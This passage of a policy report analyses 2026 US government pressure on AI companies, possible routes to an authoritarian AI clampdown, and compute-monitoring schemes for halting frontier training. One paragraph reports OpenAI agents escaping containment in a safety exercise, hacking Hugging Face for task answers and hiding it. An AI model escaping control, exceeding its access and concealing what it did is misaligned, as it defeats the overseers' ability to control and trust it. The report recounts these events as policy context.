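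The government won in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that a refusal mid-operation could lead to deaths. The majority found this fear reasonable. It also held that the law did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, a point on which the dissenting judge disagreed.

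The courts could reach different results partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about what had happened. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the Washington majority found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks had failed. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, doubts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority's reasoning can be confined to AI. It asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk too.

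On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called the security rationale a pretext because Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the request was still pending two days later. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems, and its contractors may have to stop using Claude in their military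 work, though they can still use it elsewhere.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because it would not allow the uses the military needed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which recounts the interview, adds that American forces had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. This continued use is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger, although an army cannot easily replace software during a war.

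None of this crippled Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, compares the $200 million contract with the company's annualised revenue, which rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. The Pentagon also had little need to seize the company, since by May it had agreements with Google, xAI and six other companies for its classified systems.

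### Requests, shares and promises

The administration also won concessions from AI companies without issuing orders. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but Anthropic's experience that month had shown what officials could do to a company that declined to withdraw a model. And because the government had only made a request, there was no order for a judge to review.

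On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework in which government and companies would evaluate frontier models together. Anthropic had already worked with American and British government testers on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the model's release, but that did not protect it when Commerce acted on a new report ten days later.

The same month, the possibility of the government owning part of AI companies came up in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), published on 5 June. In early July, reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund so that Americans would share in the industry's profits.

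By late October the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares, or rights to acquire them, at a cost of about $30 billion. Analysts quoted in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* consider the legal authority for many of these deals untested. The largest holding in the chip industry is 9.9% of Intel. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over past ties to China, and days later announced that the chief executive had agreed to hand over the stake.

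Supporters of the government's stakes in private companies see a return for taxpayers and a way to strengthen industries that matter for security. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Congress never approved the programme and that the government, which is supposed to be a neutral referee, will be tempted to favour companies it partly owns. That temptation would be strong in the AI industry, which has only a few serious competitors. A government that held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would profit from keeping Anthropic's next model off the market.

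A 5% shareholding is far short of nationalisation. It would not let the government appoint managers or direct research, unless it came with special veto rights like those the government holds over U.S. Steel. The government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier training, dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 over alleged misconduct. Less than two weeks later its board took him back, reportedly after intense lobbying by the White House. The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time, although by early December Trump was reportedly considering a stake.

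The administration turned to voluntary promises on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a safety accord covering internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building data centres rapidly despite local objections. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

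CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the Force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and a committee of its board is to have reviewed its compliance. The companies are free to miss these deadlines, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

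### State capture or clumsy security policy?

The tests for telling prohibition, state capture and lawful regulation apart give these results for the American measures:

| Measure | What does it forbid? | Does the state exempt itself? | Who can overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Giving most foreigners access to two models without a licence | American officials fell outside the order, but Anthropic switched the models off for all customers | Commerce, Congress, and courts on narrow grounds |
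| Supply-chain designation | Using Anthropic's products in military systems and contracts | No, the state restricts its own purchases | Courts, which have struck down one of two designations |
| GPT-5.6 request | Nothing, formally | No rule to be exempt from | OpenAI, by refusing |
| Review order of 2 June | Nothing; participation is voluntary | No rule to be exempt from | The president, a successor or Congress |
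| Government shareholdings | Nothing, unless the shares carry veto rights | The state becomes a part-owner | The company before it agrees; Congress afterwards |
| Accord and the Force | Nothing enforceable | The promises bind only companies | Any company, by withdrawing |

No measure in the table stops anyone from training a model, so none amounts to prohibition. State capture is harder to rule out. Anthropic refused the military's terms, and officials responded with a ban that might have deprived it of its computers. A federal judge found that the officials meant to punish the company. Anthropic then received an export order that no competitor received, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. To get its models back, Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases. OpenAI accepted limits on its customers, and the White House helped decide who would run Nvidia. These steps gave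 officials influence over who may use a new model and when, which is part of what they would gain by owning the companies.

Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. Any army would hesitate to rely on software whose maker might object mid-operation. Governments have controlled exports of sensitive technology for decades, and the warning about Fable reportedly came from Amazon, which profits when Anthropic does well. Commerce dropped the order after eighteen days. When the California court blocked the first designation, the federal purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its list of suppliers. Officials also acted inconsistently, excluding Anthropic from military systems while showing a keen interest in Mythos. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will use them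 to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

Security concerns explain the June order better than Hegseth's February announcement. A report of a dangerous jailbreak is a reason to act fast, even if officials misjudged it. There is no comparable reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its own accounts department. Selective treatment also weakens the security explanation for June, but that could have been a result of haste, since Commerce was reacting to a report about one model.

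These steps fell short of state capture because judges could still check the government, and did so in 2026. Judges could review a designation, but OpenAI had no order to appeal, and Anthropic is unlikely to sue over promises it made to get its models back. Officials have learned that pressure on one company can produce commitments about products it has not yet built, and they can use the same method again without planning a takeover. The rehearing in Washington could change how much pressure they can apply. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier partly because the supplier is able to alter its own product, which is true of every AI company that updates its models.

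## What could turn such powers into a lasting clampdown, and what would check it?

The pressure that the Trump administration put on AI companies in 2026 did not restrict training, and judges and voters could still undo it. A lasting clampdown would need a government that wanted to restrict development itself and that nobody could overrule. The United States could get such a government through a disaster, a popular backlash, or a president who keeps extending powers he already uses.

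### A disaster followed by emergency rule

1. An AI system causes mass harm, or people believe it did.
2. The president declares an emergency and orders companies to stop training or running frontier models.
3. Courts and Congress go along with this because they fear a second disaster.
4. The danger passes, but the president keeps the emergency in force and uses it against anyone who objects.

Emergencies tend to outlast their causes. George W. Bush declared one three days after the attacks of September 2001, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. Elections continued throughout, so a long emergency does not by itself make an autocracy. A darker precedent is Germany in 1933, where President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, the press and assembly the day after the Reichstag building burned. The decree stayed in force until 1945. But Hitler was already chancellor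 when the building burned, and his party was already attacking its opponents, so he would probably have looked for another opportunity if the fire had not given him one.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a mild test of how American politicians react. In the most serious, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban the most powerful systems. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump, who has called warnings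 about AI a "hoax", settled for voluntary promises from the companies.

That is weak evidence about a catastrophe, since a computer break-in frightens people much less than thousands of deaths would. But it suggests that a president who thinks the country needs AI will look for a response that keeps development going. After a real disaster, such a president might choose state capture, blaming one company and putting the others under military supervision.

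Disasters can also lead to lawful bans. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022. The power companies sued, and in 2016 the constitutional court upheld most of the law but ruled that the companies were owed some compensation.

### A backlash that a strongman adopts

1. AI destroys many jobs, or frightens many people.
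2. The established parties do too little to satisfy them.
3. A candidate who promises to crush the AI companies wins power.
4. The new leader weakens the courts and rigs later elections.
5. The leader keeps the promise, and does not simply take the companies over.

Many Americans already dislike how AI is developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so an outsider could win support on the issue. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes another poll, in which 57% called AI bad for society, 65% saw a high risk that it would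 eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction.

These answers are far from a demand for prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about half of those in the first survey wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation. Half of those in the second poll thought AI was good for them personally.

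People can also act on their anger without a strongman. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that would halt construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. Axios notes that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, are on the same side of the issue. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including about 33 restrictive ones that voters passed. Most of these voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such local limits could slow the industry considerably, and voters could repeal them.

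The last step in the chain is the most doubtful. A leader elected on anger about jobs could tax AI companies, hand out their shares or forbid layoffs, and still want the technology for the police and army. A right-wing strongman who attacked AI would also divide his supporters, since 51% of Republicans think it is good for society. On the left, the most prominent opponent of AI is a senator working through ordinary legislation.

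### A president who keeps going

1. A president uses security powers to punish an AI company he dislikes.
2. Other companies grant informal requests to avoid the same treatment.
3. Congress does not investigate, and courts defer to the president or cannot make him obey.
4. The president or his party stays in office through unfair elections, and officials go on deciding who may build what.

This path requires neither a catastrophe nor a new movement. The Trump administration took the early steps in its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI. The later steps depend on the condition of American democracy, which the V-Dem Institute in Sweden measures by combining the judgements of thousands of scholars. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 fall in the American score as the largest in a single year since the institute's data begin in 1789.

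| Measure, with its scale | Before (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Congress's constraints on the president (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Courts' constraints on the president (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Oversight of the executive (0 to 4) | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on the main index and is no longer rated a liberal democracy, though it is still rated an electoral one. According to Nord and colleagues, a decline of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

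Scores of this kind depend on experts' opinions, which dramatic news may influence, but the pattern in the table is still informative. Congress weakened far more than the courts did. The election scores hardly moved, but they were out of date because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years and was still using its view of the 2024 vote. In November 2026 voters gave the opposition majorities in Congress, which is good evidence that elections could still hurt a president.

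Trump has also resisted slowing AI because he fears that doing so would give China an advantage. So if he or a like-minded successor escaped all checks, state capture would be much more likely than a ban.

### What American emergency powers can compel

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, so officials could reserve computing power for military projects and leave less for private training. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be imprisoned for up to a year.

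During the contract dispute of early 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could invoke the act. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could have made the company supply a version of Claude without its usual restrictions, because Anthropic did not sell such a product. The act is much better suited to making companies work for the government than to making them stop. It originally allowed the government to seize property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

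**Emergency economic powers** come mainly from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat largely from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could cut an AI company off from foreign customers, investors and suppliers, and breaking such an order carries up to 20 years in prison. The law does not cover purely domestic dealings, though few large AI companies could manage without foreign money or chips made in Taiwan. It also exempts the exchange of information, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

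**Invention secrecy orders** bar inventors from disclosing the contents of a patent application if officials decide that publication would harm national security. The patent office withholds the patent, and an inventor who publishes anyway risks two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. AI companies can largely avoid these orders by not applying for patents, and most already keep their training methods as trade secrets. An order would also do little to stop a company from using its own method in secret.

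**Classification** makes it a crime for people with access to certain secrets to reveal them. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. That could cover a model trained under a military contract, but not weights a company produced with its own money. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but has not.

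None of these laws lets a president forbid Americans outright to train a model. But he could combine them with export controls and bans on government purchasing to deprive a company of foreign staff, customers and capital until it could no longer afford frontier training. This would work better against one company than against the whole industry, because the government would need a legal excuse for each order and the economic damage would hurt the government too.

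### What stands in the way

A president might also act without clear legal authority, as Harry Truman did in 1952 when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power, and he returned the mills the same day. The ruling remains the most important precedent against a president who tries to take over AI companies by decree.

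The Supreme Court also ruled against Trump in February 2026, holding that the 1977 emergency law does not authorise tariffs. Nord and colleagues recount that he called the justices "fools" and imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different provision. AI companies could face the same problem if a court struck down one legal basis for a clampdown and the president found another. Nord and colleagues also note that his administration has refused to follow some court orders. If that became routine, guards could remain at a company's data centre even after it won in court.

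Congress can end a national emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats won majorities in November but would need Republican votes to reach that threshold. Their more practical options are to call officials to testify and to refuse to fund an enforcement agency. Most of the Defense Production Act also expires unless Congress renews it.

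The states are a weaker check here than in many other disputes. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the federal government cannot order state police to carry out a federal programme. That ruling would seriously hinder a campaign against millions of people running small models at home, but federal agents would need little local help to close a few dozen large data centres. A state could sue to protect its data centres, but it could not lawfully keep the agents out.

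Free-speech protection is strong when officials punish criticism. Four federal judges struck down Trump's orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, although the government has appealed. Researchers could use the same protection to defend published papers, and a federal appeals court has treated source code as speech. It is less clear that training a model counts as speech.

The protection also weakens when Congress passes the restriction. In January 2025 the Supreme Court accepted the government's security reasons and unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, though Trump then declined to enforce the law for months. Judges had blocked the ban Trump ordered on his own in 2020, so a company has a better chance against a president acting alone than against a statute.

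The money at stake discourages a ban more than a takeover. Closing Anthropic would wipe out shares worth almost $2 trillion, and many of the people losing money would be voters with pensions. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so buying the company lawfully would cost well over a third of a year's federal revenue, but a president who could ignore the courts would not have to pay. An autocrat may also accept large investor losses in exchange for political control, as China's campaign against its technology companies showed.

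### Banning superintelligence by statute

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive AI bill yet to reach Congress. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, both enforced by a new cabinet department. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

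In the House version, the pause would apply to models above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which the head of the new department would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A model with 100 billion weights would cross that threshold if trained on about 17 trillion fragments of text. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, the department could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

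The permanent ban may be broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because a system need only match humans, the definition would cover systems far less capable than those people usually associate with superintelligence, and a strict regulator might apply it to models that companies already sell.

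A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind are among the current AI company employees who support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce it, wrote that the pause and the ban should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Neither version has left committee. Both lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

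Even with its long prison terms, such a law would be lawful regulation and not autocratic in itself, because companies could challenge it in court and a later Congress could repeal it.

The bill could still help an autocrat, depending on how Congress drafts it. The pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has made its rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The power to change the threshold each year could bring much smaller models under the ban, or release a favoured company from it. Fixed deadlines and quick appeals would reduce these risks, but would not help much against a president who ignored judges.

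### Would public ownership be safer?

Adam Thierer opposes almost every form of government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This includes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. In his view, competition shows which ideas work because firms can fail, while a government that part-owns AI companies has to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He expects government control to reduce innovation, weaken the country's competitive position and endanger free speech. For problems such as lost jobs, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

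His argument about competition is less persuasive at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford to compete. His warning about speech is stronger, since a government that owned the leading chatbots could influence what millions of people read.

Supporters of public ownership start from distrust of the companies. Senator Sanders has proposed that the public own half the stock of the largest AI firms through a national wealth fund. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go further. It argues that if executives are right that their products will ruin many people's livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a narrower proposal that would apply if investors turned away. They point out that the founders of both companies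 promised to protect humanity from reckless corporations, and argue that market incentives then turned the firms into corporate giants guarding their investors' interests.

Both sides tend to judge public ownership by how an ordinary American government would use it. While elections remain fair, voters can remove a government that manages AI badly, and Congress can sell the shares, as the government returned the telephone network to private owners in 1919 after a year of wartime control. But a president whose government already owns the companies would not need to seize them if elections failed. Public ownership would therefore make the third route quicker, even though its supporters oppose autocracy.

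### Has anyone forecast a clampdown?

Published predictions mostly concern the government taking over AI development. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He expected national security officials to step in because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He did not predict that they would stop the work.

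In March 2026 the chief executive of Palantir, a data company that works for the military, warned Silicon Valley that taking white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces would lead to "the nationalization of our technology", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The same month, Altman mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but said he did not know what would happen.

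These people all had an interest in how the government treated AI companies, and none of them gave a probability. V-Dem's scores measure what has already happened and do not predict how long it will last. There appears to be no published forecast that gives a probability and a date for an authoritarian government halting frontier AI development.

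## What would a government have to control to stop AI development?

Even a government that nobody can overrule would have to enforce a ban on frontier training. Developers need skilled people, data, algorithms (the methods of training) and compute. The first three are hard to confiscate, because anyone can copy data and algorithms, and researchers carry what they know in their heads. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Because chips can't be copied in this way, a clampdown has a much better chance of working if officials concentrate on compute.

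### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make compute a good point of control:

- It is detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, along with the power supply and cooling to run them.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone.
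- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are, so a law can set a numerical limit.
- It comes from very few suppliers, and new ones would need many years and billions of dollars to catch up.

Governments could stop the production of new AI chips by controlling a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper's market figures date from 2020 to 2023, but the supply chain is still narrow.

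Ownership of finished chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the group's public database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, by September 2026. Any large state could post guards at that many sites. The database does not cover the rest of the world's AI compute, but the American government could learn about much of it by questioning the five companies.

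Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so officials who find one would still need the owner's records or their own people inside to tell whether it is being used to develop AI.

### One large training run

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, and a company decides to do one anyway in 90 days. Assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so:

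- each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations;
- the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips;
- at 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

The power figure is realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. It also estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same run would need about 18 MW on chips two years newer.

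Satellite images would show a data centre as a large building, distinguishable from a warehouse mainly by the rows of cooling equipment on its roof or beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of that size at around 500 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Epoch AI already finds such sites without any police powers. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers pick up leads from news and satellite images, then study building permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and compute.

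Grid operators would probably know about a large AI data centre before it opened, because a company cannot draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes without arranging a connection. During a training run, they would see high demand day and night. Climate simulations can look similar, so the meter readings would justify an inspection but not prove a violation. The company could generate its own power, but that is also hard to hide. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and reported 33 gas turbines running, though the company had applied for permits for only 15.

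**Suppliers** would have records of around 4,000 servers, each with eight chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost close to $1 billion, a payment that banks would notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends looking beyond chip sales, since data centres need many other specialised components, and the makers of those components could tell investigators where they were sent.

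A company could bury the site or put it inside a factory. Sastry and colleagues note that underground data centres exist, though nobody had shown one housing an AI supercomputer when they wrote. A state could hide a site more easily than a company hiding from its own government, because the company would need builders, electricians and a power supply, all within reach of the police.

The advantage shrinks if the government sets a lower limit. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW, which is too little power for satellites to detect reliably. Training more slowly helps the company less, because the original run would still need about 8,000 chips and 11 MW if it were spread over a whole year.

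### A system for stopping AI development

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a fuller system for restraining AI. Barnett and Aaron Scher, who has studied how to police AI research, both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development. That gives them a reason to present a halt as achievable, although most of Barnett's paper is about how governments could lose the ability to impose one.

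1. **A compute threshold.** Governments ban training runs above a set number of operations. Barnett follows a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets the ban at 10²⁴ and requires monitoring above 10²². The ban would catch models about a third as large, in training compute, as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.
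2. **Consolidation.** Owners move their AI chips into monitored data centres unless they have only a small cluster. The draft draws the line at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which, running flat out, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. Officials would have to deal with universities and small firms as well as the technology giants.
3. **Hardware monitoring.** Inspectors check that the chips are not doing forbidden training and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.
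4. **Tracking of new chips.** Officials follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, so that no new ones reach hidden clusters.
5. **Limits on research.** Governments restrict work on more efficient training methods, which would otherwise let developers build dangerous models below the threshold.

Barnett also wants states to check on one another, because he is designing a worldwide halt. A government that wanted to stop AI development only in its own territory could omit these checks.

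People could still use existing models under this system. Barnett considers this politically helpful, since businesses would keep the tools they depend on. Officials also wouldn't have to police inference, which needs far fewer chips than training. But if somebody trained a model too dangerous for anyone to use, officials would have to monitor even small clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten, whose organisation campaigns on extinction risks, explain how the monitoring could work inside a data centre. Cameras watch the chips, while instruments measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can cut power to the whole building and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could guard known sites and track new chips even with a low threshold. Finding chips that people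 already own is harder. Of roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. One per cent of that last group would be enough for the 10²⁶ run.

A police force could do better than Epoch because it can demand sales records and question distributors, and it needs to find only the chips inside its own borders. But the first weeks of a clampdown would matter a great deal, because owners who expected confiscation would have a strong reason to move their chips before inspectors arrived.

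### Which hardware controls exist?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist Samar Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close each is to being ready for use. Some fall into two readiness groups because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; power monitoring; physical inspections; suspending cloud customers; export controls; licences based on what developers report |
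| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers; a register of chips; software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters that measure how much work a chip has done; cryptographic proof of what a company trained; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically; chips that cannot join large clusters |

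To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

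An off-switch would let the authorities disable or slow a chip, not just locate it. In one design, thousands of small circuits on the chip each need a fresh digital licence from the authorities, and the chip stops working when the licences run out. In another, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips contained them. A government that wanted to act next year would therefore have to do without them.

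Ansari's main finding is that the controls a treaty most needs are the least mature. Rival states want proof that a data centre is obeying the rules without letting foreign inspectors see the models inside, and that takes sophisticated technology. An autocrat acting at home can instead send engineers to read the company's code, or soldiers to switch off the power. A crude clampdown is technically easier than a careful one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates blunt measures, such as tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and shutting chip factories, as the most ready to use, and controls built into chips as the least ready.

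Switching off a data centre also stops the models that banks, hospitals and the police are using. To keep those running while stopping AI development, officials must be able to distinguish training models from running them. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the data centres' owners were not trying to deceive it. Nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its training as ordinary customer traffic. Inspectors with access to the code would be harder to fool, though a government might struggle to find enough people who understood the code and were willing to do the job.

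### How would officials check research?

Limits on research are harder to enforce because many experiments need only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help, but leaves open exactly which research governments should restrict.

| Target | Number | Examples | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, searches, sting operations | Inspectors may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
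| Known AI organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitored work computers, approval of research plans | American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978 |
| Use of known chips | 5 | Checking training code and data, scanning what people ask models to do | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping training methods secret, preventing the release of AI that can do AI research | American law makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default |

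Five of the 28 are not really checks. Teaching researchers the rules, for instance, may prevent violations but does not detect them. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects, and automated reviews of code and model use to work best in known organisations. He also wants inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in any training on monitored chips. A secret group might invent a better method on a small hidden cluster but would risk exposure when it tried to use the method on a large one.

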